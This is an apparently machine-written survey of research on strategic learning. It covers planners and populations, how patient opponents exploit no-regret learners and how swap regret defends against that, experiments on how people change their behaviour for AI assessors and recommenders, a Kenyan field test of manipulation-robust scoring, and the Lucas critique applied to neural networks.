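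The order of play also affects whether a planner benefits from a more powerful model. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) compares planners that choose from a smaller or a larger class of models, assuming unlimited data to rule out overfitting. A planner that leads never does worse with the larger class, because it can still commit to the best model from the smaller one, and people will respond as before.

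Handina and Mazumdar show that when people lead and the planner follows, a richer model can raise the planner's loss at equilibrium. In their example, the true relation is a straight line, and the planner can fit either a line or a line plus a bump-shaped term. For any given amount of feature inflation, the richer model fits at least as well. But people foresee which model the planner will fit, and they inflate their features by a different amount when the planner can use the richer model, which can outweigh any improvement in fit.

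The same can happen at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side leads and each plays a best response to the other. Suppose a developer's app predicts whether people will like a film, and is wrong 5% of the time without location data. If the app uses location data, 20% of users protest by giving random ratings. Any model will get half of those ratings wrong on average, so the error is at least 10%. Dropping location data would be better, but a developer who was free to use it would do so again once ratings became honest, because the extra data would improve the fit. The developer therefore has to commit in advance to a smaller class of models that excludes location data, in a way that users can see.

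Handina and Mazumdar prove a general result for games with smooth, convex losses and a single Nash equilibrium, where people's behaviour responds to changes in the model. If some other outcome would be better for the planner and no worse for the population, restricting the planner to some smaller class of models gives the planner a better equilibrium. Finding that class is harder, because their proof constructs it using the population's loss function, which a planner may not know.

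### Lenders that adapt too quickly

Later work suggests that fast retraining can hurt the planner. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers who gradually switch to whatever strategy has been earning more. Good borrowers, who would repay anyway, can make an extra effort to look better or do nothing. Bad borrowers can fake their applications or truly improve. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Moderate lenders can't detect faking, while strict lenders reject fakers but also good borrowers who make no extra effort.

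In the main comparison of speeds, 85% of borrowers are good. A repaid loan earns the lender 20 and a default loses it 50. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, real effort costs 5 and faking costs 1. The market can settle in two ways, with these average payoffs:

| Where the market settles | Lender, per applicant | Good borrower | Bad borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lenders, good borrowers make the effort, bad ones fake and fail | 17 | 45 | −1 |
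| Moderate lenders, good borrowers do nothing, bad ones fake and succeed | 9.5 | 50 | 49 |

When lenders and borrowers adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to the moderate outcome, which is worse for lenders. When lenders adapted five times as fast, 52% did. This is because, if all bad borrowers fake, lenders do better by being moderate while more than about 44% of good borrowers have yet to make the effort. Fast lenders become moderate during this period, and good borrowers then have no reason to make the effort. Slower lenders stay strict long enough for good borrowers to adapt.

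Couto and colleagues say this result doesn't entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues, who found that both sides can gain from a fast planner, and suggest that the presence of many lenders may explain the difference. The two results seem compatible, though, because in both a faster planner makes the outcome that the population would choose as leader more likely. That outcome is also good for the planner in the regressions, but here it costs lenders nearly half their profit.

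Lenders in this market would therefore like to slow down, and so might borrowers if they could choose their own pace. Zrnic and colleagues point out that when both sides want to lead, each may keep slowing down to do so, possibly until they stop interacting.

### Telling who leads in a real system

An observer could start by comparing the time between model releases with the time people take to adjust. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic settles within hours of a change in navigation advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. A company that released a new model every month would therefore adapt more slowly than drivers but faster than borrowers. Only released models count in this comparison, so a planner could train all day and still lead if people adjust between releases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* describes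 earlier work on "lazy" deployment, in which a planner updates its model many times before releasing it.

An observer can measure how long people take to adapt by tracking how much their behaviour changes from week to week after a release. If the changes become small well before the next release, the planner is slow enough to lead. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) shows this pattern in a simulation with 12 agents, whose behaviour settled quickly while the designer's policy was still changing slowly. The simulation gave the designer much smaller steps from the start, so it illustrates how such a gap looks in data but is not evidence that real designers are slow. If behaviour is still shifting when the next model arrives, neither of the two theorems is much help.

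Changes in the planner's own policy are harder to interpret. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) proposes a measure of how strongly information from the environment changes a learning planner's decision rule. In its simulations, a planner that took account of its own effect on people scored between 2 and 7.5 times as high on this measure as one that didn't. A planner whose policy changes a lot in response to people may therefore be anticipating them rather than merely following them.

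Speed alone also can't show that the population leads. Borrowers who take years to understand a credit score are slow, but they may not be thinking about how the lender will react. The observer should check whether people's behaviour benefits them under the current policy. Followers' behaviour does, whereas leaders give something up now because they expect the policy to change, as drivers do when they log off at the normal fare.

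Uber could get stronger evidence from an experiment in which it announces that fares in some randomly chosen districts will not surge for a month. If drivers had been logging off to raise fares, the mass switch-offs should stop in those districts and continue elsewhere. If they had been logging off for other reasons, such as a lack of passengers, the announcement should make little difference.

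## How a patient opponent can exploit a learning system

The Uber drivers who log off together only have to wait until fares surge, but the fraudster with 30 SIM cards prepared for months. An AI system that sets pay or prices can also exploit people, by offering good terms until they have adjusted to them and then making the terms worse.

The same theory covers a lender's AI system and a worker who learns by trial and error. Each is a *learner*, which adjusts its actions to past results, and faces an *opponent*, which plans ahead and knows how the learner adjusts. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under a mild condition an opponent can get about its Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. It only has to repeat the strategy it would commit to if it moved first, and the learner will settle on the best response. A learning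 algorithm is *manipulable* if, in some game, an opponent can beat its Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

### A learner that reacts too late

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses a game from Deng and colleagues to explain the problem. The table gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

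| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but Mid is the learner's best response to Down. Suppose the opponent commits to playing Up with probability p in every round. If p is below ½, the learner's best response is Mid and the opponent gets −2. If p is between ½ and about 0.91, the best response is Right and the opponent gets 2 − 4p, which is at most zero. Above 0.91, the learner plays Left and the opponent gets zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

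Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

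The opponent gets nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, which averages 0.9 a round. Replacing the 0.1 in the table with a smaller positive number brings the average closer to 1. The learner should have switched to Mid soon after round 500, but by then Mid's total was −500, and it took the whole second half to catch up.

Algorithms that behave like this are called *mean-based*. In a game of T rounds, if an action's total payoff is more than γT below the best action's, a mean-based learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including exponential weights, which makes an action more likely each time it does well. Retraining on all past data, which can help a planner reach stability, similarly depends on the whole history. According to Hartline, a seller in a repeated auction can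 take the entire value of the goods from a mean-based buyer.

### Regret that ordinary regret misses

Ordinary regret does not measure the learner's mistake. The learner gained 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 before it switched, and got nothing from Right, so its total is zero. Playing the best single action throughout would also have earned zero. The learner therefore has no regret, even though the opponent gained 900 points.

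*Swap regret* uses a stricter comparison. It is the most the learner could have gained by going back and replacing each of its actions, wherever it used that action, with some other action:

swap regret = max over f of Σₜ [u(f(bₜ), aₜ) − u(bₜ, aₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the opponent's and the learner's actions in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and f is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret is limited to rules that replace every action with a single fixed action. In the game above, the learner played Right 450 times, always against Down, and Mid would have earned 1 more each time. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 a round.

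A *no-swap-regret learner* is an algorithm whose swap regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does. It avoids the trap because it evaluates each action on the rounds in which it used that action. When it switches from Left to Right, it has used Right in almost no earlier rounds, so the 500 rounds of Up no longer count against Mid. After a few rounds of Down, Mid would have done better than Right, so the learner switches to Mid. The opponent then loses 2 in nearly every remaining round.

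Hartline describes a standard way to build such a learner from ordinary ones. The algorithm runs a separate no-regret learner for each action. The learner for an action, such as Right, learns what to do in rounds when the whole algorithm would play that action. Each learner outputs a probability for every action, and the algorithm combines these so that its chance of following an action's learner equals its chance of playing that action. The algorithm's swap regret is at most the sum of the separate learners' ordinary regrets. With k actions, guaranteeing a given level of swap regret per round takes about k times as many rounds as guaranteeing the same level of ordinary regret.

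### Why the protection works

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get more than its Stackelberg value per round from a no-swap-regret learner, apart from an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, work out how often the opponent played each of its own actions in those rounds, and call this mixture α.
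2. If some other action would have done clearly better than b against α, replacing b would have brought a clear gain. Low swap regret allows this in only a tiny share of rounds. In the rest, b is a best response to α.
3. In those rounds, the opponent did as well as if it had committed to α and the learner had responded with b. By definition, no commitment brings more than the Stackelberg value.
4. The opponent's average over all rounds is therefore at most the Stackelberg value, plus a small amount for the exceptions.

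The cumulative learner fails at the second step. It played Right only against Down, and Right is not the best response to Down.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. For any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent gets more than its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin. Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning is still enough to prevent this when one side's gain is always the other's loss, or when the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only replacement rule that swap regret adds is exchanging them, and the gain from doing so is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. A system that can only pay or refuse a claim is therefore safer than one that chooses among several credit limits.

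### Where the protection fails

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. In another of Hartline's examples, the opponent gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner gets a small amount, say 0.01, for playing Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is zero, because a learner that expects any chance of Up will play Right. But suppose the opponent always plays Up and the learner mistakenly plays Left half the time. The learner's swap regret is only 0.005 a round, while the opponent gets 0.5 a round on average. For an algorithm designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound in Hartline's review falls to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds.

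A second problem arises when the learner has private information, as bidders do in auctions. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that the theorem of Deng and colleagues extends to a wide class of problems in which the learner has no private information, even if the opponent has some. When the learner does have some, the limit on the opponent's gains can fail. If the information changes at random from round to round, the learner can restore the limit by keeping stronger versions of swap regret low.

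*Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) gives the example of an advertiser that uses a learning algorithm to bid on a platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertising slot is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10 to the advertiser, and that the platform doesn't know which. If the platform has to set one price and keep it, it will charge 6 and always sell, because a price of 10 would sell only half the time and bring in 5 on average. An advertiser that values the slot at 10 then gains 4 per slot.

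A platform that adapts can do better. It first charges 8 and watches. An advertiser with a value of 10 learns to buy, and one with a value of 6 learns not to. The platform then charges 9.9 or 5.9 accordingly, for an average of 7.9, and leaves the advertiser 0.1 per slot. Okumura proves that a platform can do this to every no-regret learner, including every no-swap-regret learner. At a price of 9.9, buying is still better than not buying, so the advertiser has no regret. Revealing its value harmed it, but regret doesn't measure this loss because it takes the sequence of prices as given. The earlier theorem still holds, because a platform that knew the advertiser's value from the start would have a Stackelberg value of about 10, and the platform learns that value by testing the advertiser.

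Learners that would each be safe alone can also be vulnerable together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two no-swap-regret learners. In each round, the opponent chooses 0 or 1, both learners try to match it, and the opponent gets 1 if the learners choose differently. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the counts of 0s and 1s stay nearly equal, so both learners keep choosing almost at random and differ about half the time. Under any fixed strategy, even coin flips, one number usually gets ahead. Both learners then lean towards that number and differ less often, so the opponent does better by alternating than by committing to any fixed strategy.

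The example proves that joint exploitation is possible, but the gain it guarantees is only about 0.00001 a round. That gain per round doesn't vanish in longer games, and larger gains may be possible in other games.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that protect the learners jointly if all of them follow the same procedure. Each learner must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers prove that no fast method can give this protection in all games unless Nash equilibria can also be found quickly. Learners that shared secret random numbers could avoid this computational problem by acting as one player. But the learners in the paper's main example are rival sellers on a marketplace, who may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

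### Pay that stops halfway

The AI system can also be the opponent, with people as the learners. If those people are no-swap-regret learners without private information, these theorems imply that the system can't do better in the long run by changing its policy repeatedly than by committing to the best fixed one.

Lin and Chen calculate how close such a planner will get to its Stackelberg value. If people's swap regret averages δ per round, the planner can exceed that value by at most an amount proportional to δ, but can fall short by an amount proportional to √δ. For example, if δ is 0.01, people might spend a tenth of all rounds choosing an action that is 0.1 worse for them. They lose only 0.01 per round on average, but each of those choices may be very bad for the planner.

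Against mean-based learners, a planner can gain by changing its policy. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer that pays a worker for each success. A success is worth 1 to the employer, which can't see how hard the worker tries. In their simplest example, the worker has three options:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
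|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

If the employer pays slightly more than 1/3 per success in every round, moderate effort is best for the worker, and the employer makes (1 − 1/3) × 1/2 = 1/3 a round. If it pays slightly more than 2/3, full effort is best for the worker, and the employer again makes 1/3 a round, and no fixed contract earns it more.

Now suppose the job lasts 1,200 rounds and the worker is mean-based. The employer pays just over 2/3 per success for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. In the first half, the worker makes full effort and earns 1/6 a round after costs, or 100 in total. Moderate effort would have earned the same, with expected pay of 1/3 a round and an effort cost of 1/6. When pay stops, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 a round and the total for moderate effort by only 1/6, so the worker switches to moderate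 effort. The worker continues without pay for the remaining 600 rounds because the total for moderate effort stays above zero, the total for doing nothing, until the job ends. The table compares the results, leaving out the tiny extra payments.

| Contract | Employer's total | Worker's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 per success throughout | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 2/3 per success throughout | 400 | 200 | 600 |
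| 2/3 for 600 rounds, then nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The employer makes 25% more with the changing contract than under either fixed contract. Compared with steady pay of 2/3, the worker loses 200. The employer gains half of that, and nobody gets the other half because the worker makes less effort. Compared with steady pay of 1/3, the worker is no worse off over the whole job, because its earnings from the first half make up for its unpaid work in the second.

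Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when the employer pays a share of the value produced, the best changing contract always has this form, offering one rate for a time and then nothing. They also find a range of cases in which both sides do better than under the best fixed contract, which leads to little effort although much more would be worthwhile. An employer that plans to stop paying later can afford to offer more at first, and the worker keeps part of the extra value. A no-swap-regret worker would have been offered only the fixed contract and earned less. An algorithm that protects people better against exploitation can therefore leave them worse off if the employer knows they use it and adjusts its offer.

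The employer has to know when the job will end. In the example, if the job ended after 600 rounds, the employer would have gained nothing over a fixed contract. If it went on after round 1,200 without pay, the worker would stop making any effort. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the advantage of changing the contract shrinks as the end date becomes more uncertain.

Outside such simple contracts, exploitation is also hard to plan. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, cite a proof that finding the best long-run strategy against a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general, even for an opponent that knows all of the learner's payoffs. An opponent that doesn't know them may need exponentially many rounds to get close to its Stackelberg value. The learner responds to the average of the whole history,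 which is also what makes it exploitable. To see how it responds to a very different policy, the opponent has to use that policy long enough to change the average. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose that the opponent change its policy in small steps, which can lead it to a policy that no small change would improve. The number of rounds needed then grows manageably with the size of the game, but still exponentially with the precision required.

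### Testing the opponent and opting out

Okumura also designs a defence for learners with private information, such as the advertiser. It requires an option to stop trading and has three phases:

1. **Test.** The algorithm tries each action the same number of times in a fixed order, whatever the advertiser's value is. It records what each action gets and what it costs.
2. **Learn.** The algorithm gradually drops actions that are clearly worse for the advertiser. It also keeps checking the results of each action it uses against the test phase.
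3. **Opt out.** If the results differ from those in the test phase by more than chance would explain, the algorithm stops trading permanently.

The platform learns nothing about the advertiser's value during the test, because every advertiser behaves the same way. Later behaviour reveals the value, but by then the platform can't use that information without losing the advertiser. If it charged 6 during the test and then raised the price to 9.9, the algorithm would leave, and the platform would lose 6 a round for the rest of the game. The platform therefore has to choose its terms before it knows the advertiser's value, much as if it had committed to them.

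Okumura proves that, in the long run, the advertiser gets at least what it would have got if the platform had committed to its most profitable fixed terms. If the platform wasn't adapting, the algorithm also learns about as fast as any algorithm can. The test tries each action about √T times in T rounds, so with three actions and a million rounds it takes about 3,000 rounds, or 0.3% of the total. The proof requires more actions than there are possible values, so the advertiser in the example would need two bid levels besides the option to leave.

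The defence works only if the platform believes the threat. At a price of 9.9, the advertiser would still make 0.1 per slot, so a person in its position would be tempted to return. This makes the threat time-inconsistent, so it needs software that its owner can't easily override. The defence also doesn't distinguish exploitation from an innocent change. If the platform raised prices for everyone because demand had grown, the algorithm would leave permanently and the advertiser would lose a trade that was still worth having. The defence also requires an acceptable way to opt out, which a borrower with only one possible lender may not have.

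The defence reverses the usual roles, because the learner commits to an algorithm and the opponent responds to it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the learner has only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible payoffs. The paper gives an efficient way to compute the best no-regret algorithm for that distribution. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of opponent an outcome and switches to no-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it. The paper also reports an earlier finding that, in some games, standard algorithms such as exponential weights are never the best choice, whatever the distribution.

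### What the theorems assume about people

Most of these results assume that the two sides play the same game with the same payoffs for a very large number of rounds. Someone who takes out a loan every month would need 83 years to play 1,000 rounds, and their income and needs would change many times in that period. The theorems also give a payoff in the last round the same weight as one in the first, but a real opponent may not be willing to wait for later payoffs.

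Mean-based learners look only at past payoffs, so the worker in the contract example continues for 600 rounds after the pay has stopped. Most people would notice within a few days and quit. People whose pay depends on a rule they can't see would be easier to exploit, because they would have to infer any change in the rule from noisy results. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that credit scoring is often deliberately opaque in this way.

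In the theorems, the opponent is a single player with a plan. Thousands of separate borrowers have little reason to coordinate, but a fraud ring or a large company can carry out such a plan, and so can an AI platform that deals with each person separately and keeps full records.

The assumptions fit best when software does the learning on both sides. Advertisers use automated bidding tools, and Airbnb offers its hosts automatic pricing. Such programs can play thousands of rounds quickly and may follow a standard algorithm that the platform knows. Hartline notes that frequent bidders in online advertising auctions often raise and lower their bids in cycles, as learning algorithms would. This suggests that many of these bidders behave like the learners in the theory, but it doesn't show that any platform has exploited them.

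## How people respond to AI and whether models can predict it

People react to the results they get, as bidding software does, but they also react to what they expect an AI system to reward, often before they have seen any results. Those expectations can be wrong, so to predict people's response, a planner has to know both its policy and what they believe about it.

### What people think an AI system values

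Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 people to test whether people describe themselves differently when an AI system assesses them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half expected an AI system to assess how they approached an unspecified task, and half expected a person to. On a scale from 1 to 7, those expecting an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

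The difference seems to come from a belief about AI. People who expected an AI assessor were much more likely to think that it would value analytical qualities over intuitive ones (5.79 against 4.19 on the same kind of scale). To test whether this belief caused the change, Goergen and colleagues tried to weaken it. In two experiments, people ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them, and a good result could win them a place in a research pool. The table gives the median sum of the ranks for the analytical qualities. Each person's sum can range from 10, if they put all four first, to 26, if they put all four last.

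| Assessor | First experiment (2,321 people) | Second experiment (2,370 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 18 | 19 |
| Person | 20 | 20 |
| Algorithm, after a writing exercise | 20 | 21 |

In the first experiment, people wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, then described themselves much as they would have to a human assessor. In the second, people wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, then presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people with a human assessor did. This is good evidence that the belief causes the effect, because the exercise changed only what people thought about the algorithm.

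The effect is small to moderate. It was 0.44 standard deviations in the college study, 0.30 in a representative US sample of 1,166 people, and 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job on Upwork, a freelance hiring website. The Upwork study is the closest to real hiring, but its estimate is the least certain. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.49.

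A small shift can still change who passes a cutoff. In another study, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and the assessor could be different the second time. If an employer had required an analytical score above 6, 27% of people would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one. Some of that 27% is presumably chance, since people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. People adjust to human assessors too, but less. The average analytical score was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human one and 5.85 with an AI one.

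The effect was stronger in younger people, but knowing more about AI made no significant difference to it. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when applicants learned that an AI system would do the first screening and a person would make the final decision. In exploratory results, people with an AI assessor described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks. An employer looking for creative staff could therefore lose good candidates who play down their creativity because they think an AI system won't value it.

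### Behaviour meant to teach the system

Users of a music or video service mostly want good recommendations, so they have less reason to mislead the algorithm than job applicants, who want a favourable decision. But they also adjust their behaviour to it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and had 750 people use it in two sessions. Before the second session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose. Half of the participants also expected to get personal recommendations at the end.

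People who read that the algorithm paid attention mainly to likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it paid attention mainly to listening time. People who expected recommendations behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure, which suggests that many were trying to improve what they would hear later, rather than just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

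In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on the services they normally use. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones. Others used a private browsing mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. A service that treats every skipped song as a disliked one will sometimes be wrong. It can also draw wrong conclusions from its past data if it changes what it counts. For example, if users believed for years that only likes mattered, their old listening times are little help in predicting how they would listen once they knew that listening time counted.

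Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found a similar change in bargaining. They ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the split. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to Washington University's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI system changed those decisions to teach it the behaviour they wanted. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reports that people gave up money to make the system fairer.

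These results create a problem for retraining, which treats the data as people's response to the current model. A player who would normally accept $1 may reject it to discourage such offers in future. A model fitted to these decisions would overestimate how often people reject low offers when they aren't training anything. The experiments also suggest that some people will give up a little money to influence a system. This makes it a little more plausible that a large population can lead a planner, although people would find it much harder to give up a loan than a dollar or two.

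Responses to AI also differ between populations. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a single round of a game with a person or an AI agent. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. A planner that had learned how Americans treat an AI system could therefore mispredict how people in Japan would treat it.

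### When beliefs and policy differ

In the hiring and music experiments, people's behaviour changed when only their beliefs had changed. The basic distribution map, D(θ), can't represent this because it gives one set of data for each policy. A more realistic map is D(θ, b), where b is what people believe the policy rewards. Björkegren and colleagues outline a model of this kind, in which each person acts on their own guess about the rule.

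The borrower who sends extra texts to raise her score shows how much beliefs can matter. The rule pays 3 shillings a text whatever she believes. If she knows this, she sends 30 extra, as in the earlier calculation. If she thinks it pays 1 shilling, she sends only 10 extra. If she thinks each text lowers her payment by 1 shilling, she sends 10 fewer than usual and loses 30 shillings.

The policy can also change while beliefs stay the same. If a lender changes its rule without announcing it, borrowers will keep acting on their old beliefs, and the data will barely change at first. If the lender measured the sensitivity ε at this point, it would find a value close to zero and might conclude that retraining is safe. Borrowers could respond much more strongly once they work out the new rule.

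A planner can also affect its data by changing what people believe about its system. In one experiment, a short writing exercise removed the AI assessment effect. An employer that wants more accurate self-descriptions could therefore try correcting applicants' beliefs about its system before changing the system.

### A field test in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment tested predictions of how people would respond. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard each phone habit was to change, then used the estimates to design payment rules that took into account that people would try to game them. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, based on what the app predicted about them from their phone use. If it was predicting income, for example, they earned more when the predicted income was higher.

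The researchers compared two kinds of rule:

- **The ordinary rule** came from LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors. It assumed that people would use their phones as they had before the payments began.
- **The robust rule** minimized the error that the researchers predicted after people had responded.

For income, the ordinary rule deducted about 0.4 shillings for each text a person sent and added about 0.6 for each call they made. Because texts are so easy to manipulate, the robust rule deducted only about 0.1 per text, plus another 0.1 for texts sent or received in the evening. It left the payment for calls almost unchanged.

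Participants were also randomly assigned to see either the exact rule, with a calculator for trying out different phone habits, or only the trait the app was estimating. The next table gives the typical payment error, averaged over income, intelligence and the other traits in the experiment. The error is the difference between what a person received and what they should have received given their actual trait.

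| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted if people see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule visible | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, which supports a planner that predicts responses. The improvement was statistically significant across all traits together, but for income alone it was 5% and could easily have been chance. Compared with a hidden ordinary rule, a published ordinary rule had 23% more error, and a published robust rule had only 9% more.

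A planner could have relied on the researchers' model to choose the better rule, but not to estimate how much switching would help. The model came close to the robust rule's actual error but greatly overestimated how much gaming would harm the ordinary rule. It predicted that switching to the robust rule would reduce the error by $3.76, more than seven times the actual reduction of $0.51.

When the rule was hidden, people often guessed wrongly what it rewarded. Those trying to look like high earners made about 5 fewer calls a week and sent about 12 more texts, and both changes reduced their payment. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, but the same pattern appears across all the rules. When the rule was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when it was visible.

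When rules were hidden, assuming that people would not respond at all gave the most accurate predictions of errors. When rules were visible, the model of gaming predicted errors better, but only if it allowed for unexplained differences in how easily people could game. The researchers initially set the size of these differences by a rule of thumb, and a planner that set them too high would have predicted worse than one that ignored gaming.

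A planner may not be able to afford such an experiment, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses matched the measured difficulty of changing each habit only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. Even so, they report in the online appendix that a rule for income based on the guesses reduced the error in a simulation from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the measured difficulty. For intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement, and the measured figures brought very little. Rough guesses about gaming can therefore be worth using, at least where an ordinary rule relies heavily on something easy to fake.

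The researchers used their estimates to simulate repeated retraining. The retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds but then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original rule. This favours predicting the response over retraining, although the simulated people responded exactly as the researchers' model assumed.

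A real lender can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so every rule made large errors. When people could see the rule, the typical error was larger than the average payment of $3.96 under the ordinary rule and $3.54 under the robust one. Financial regulations also prevented the researchers from making loans, so they could not test predictions of repayment.

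Each challenge in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) lasted only a week. The researchers held focus groups on the best ways to change phone habits and discussed these methods with every participant, to imitate what people might learn over a longer time. Borrowers who had dealt with the same lender for years might still find tricks that nobody in the study had thought of.

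### Predicting the response to an untried policy

In Kenya, the researchers could pay people to change one habit at a time and then predict how they would respond to a rule that combined several habits. A central bank can't run many such small experiments on a whole economy, so it has to learn mostly from one history under a few past policies. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues that this leaves machine learning open to the Lucas critique.

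Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, gives a more formal version of the argument. Suppose that the economy's next state depends on its current state, the policy action and a random shock:

next state = G(current state, policy action, shock)

A model that has learned G can predict the effect of a new policy by putting the new action into the formula. But a model trained under one policy may learn only how the economy moves from one state to the next under that policy, in which case its predictions go wrong when the policy changes.

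Learning G is enough to predict things that past decisions have already settled, such as how many machines firms will own next year after this year's investment, but not decisions that depend on expectations. A firm's investment today depends on the tax credit it expects next year, so G itself changes when the government adopts a new rule. Xu argues that a planner must then work out people's new decisions from a model of their goals and constraints, because more data from the old policy can't reveal them.

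Gupta and Imas, in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard model of an economy in which prices adjust slowly and people look ahead. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on simulated economies with different parameters, then tested it on parameters it had not seen, including a new policy.

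Given the new parameters and the shocks, the transformer predicted output, inflation and interest rates closely over 50 periods, though it slightly underestimated the largest swings. Its mean squared error was about a tenth that of a linear model of the kind Lucas criticized. It was less accurate at predicting the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates. It usually got the initial direction and rough size right, but its predictions then swung too much and sometimes changed sign. A central bank that relied on them might reverse its policy at the wrong time.

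The comparison with the linear model was not entirely fair, because the transformer was given the economy's parameters. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a reply on the blog whymacro, distinguishes systems given the equations that must hold in an economy from systems given only the information an economist would have. In response to such comments, Gupta and Imas ran another test in which they gave the transformer only the observed variables. It still did much better than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden conditions from observed data.

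These results show that a neural network can apply some of what it learns to a similar policy. This supports using a planner that predicts responses. But the transformer in the main experiment had learned from many versions of the same economy. A central bank has data from only one version, and nobody can give it the true parameters. Gupta and Imas limit their conclusion to modest policy changes in an economy whose underlying structure stays the same, and say simple transformers do not abolish the Lucas critique.

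### Training on simulated policies

Xu tested neural networks trained on data from a narrower range of conditions. The benchmark uses *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which derive an economy's behaviour from people's goals, constraints and expectations. The New Keynesian model is one example. The networks predicted the next state of the economies in these models, and Xu measured their errors in standard deviations of the economies' variables.

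Under familiar conditions, the networks' errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. After shocks five times as large as a typical one, the errors of the most flexible networks rose to between 3 and 4. Flexible networks fit familiar data well, but those data don't constrain their predictions far outside the usual range.

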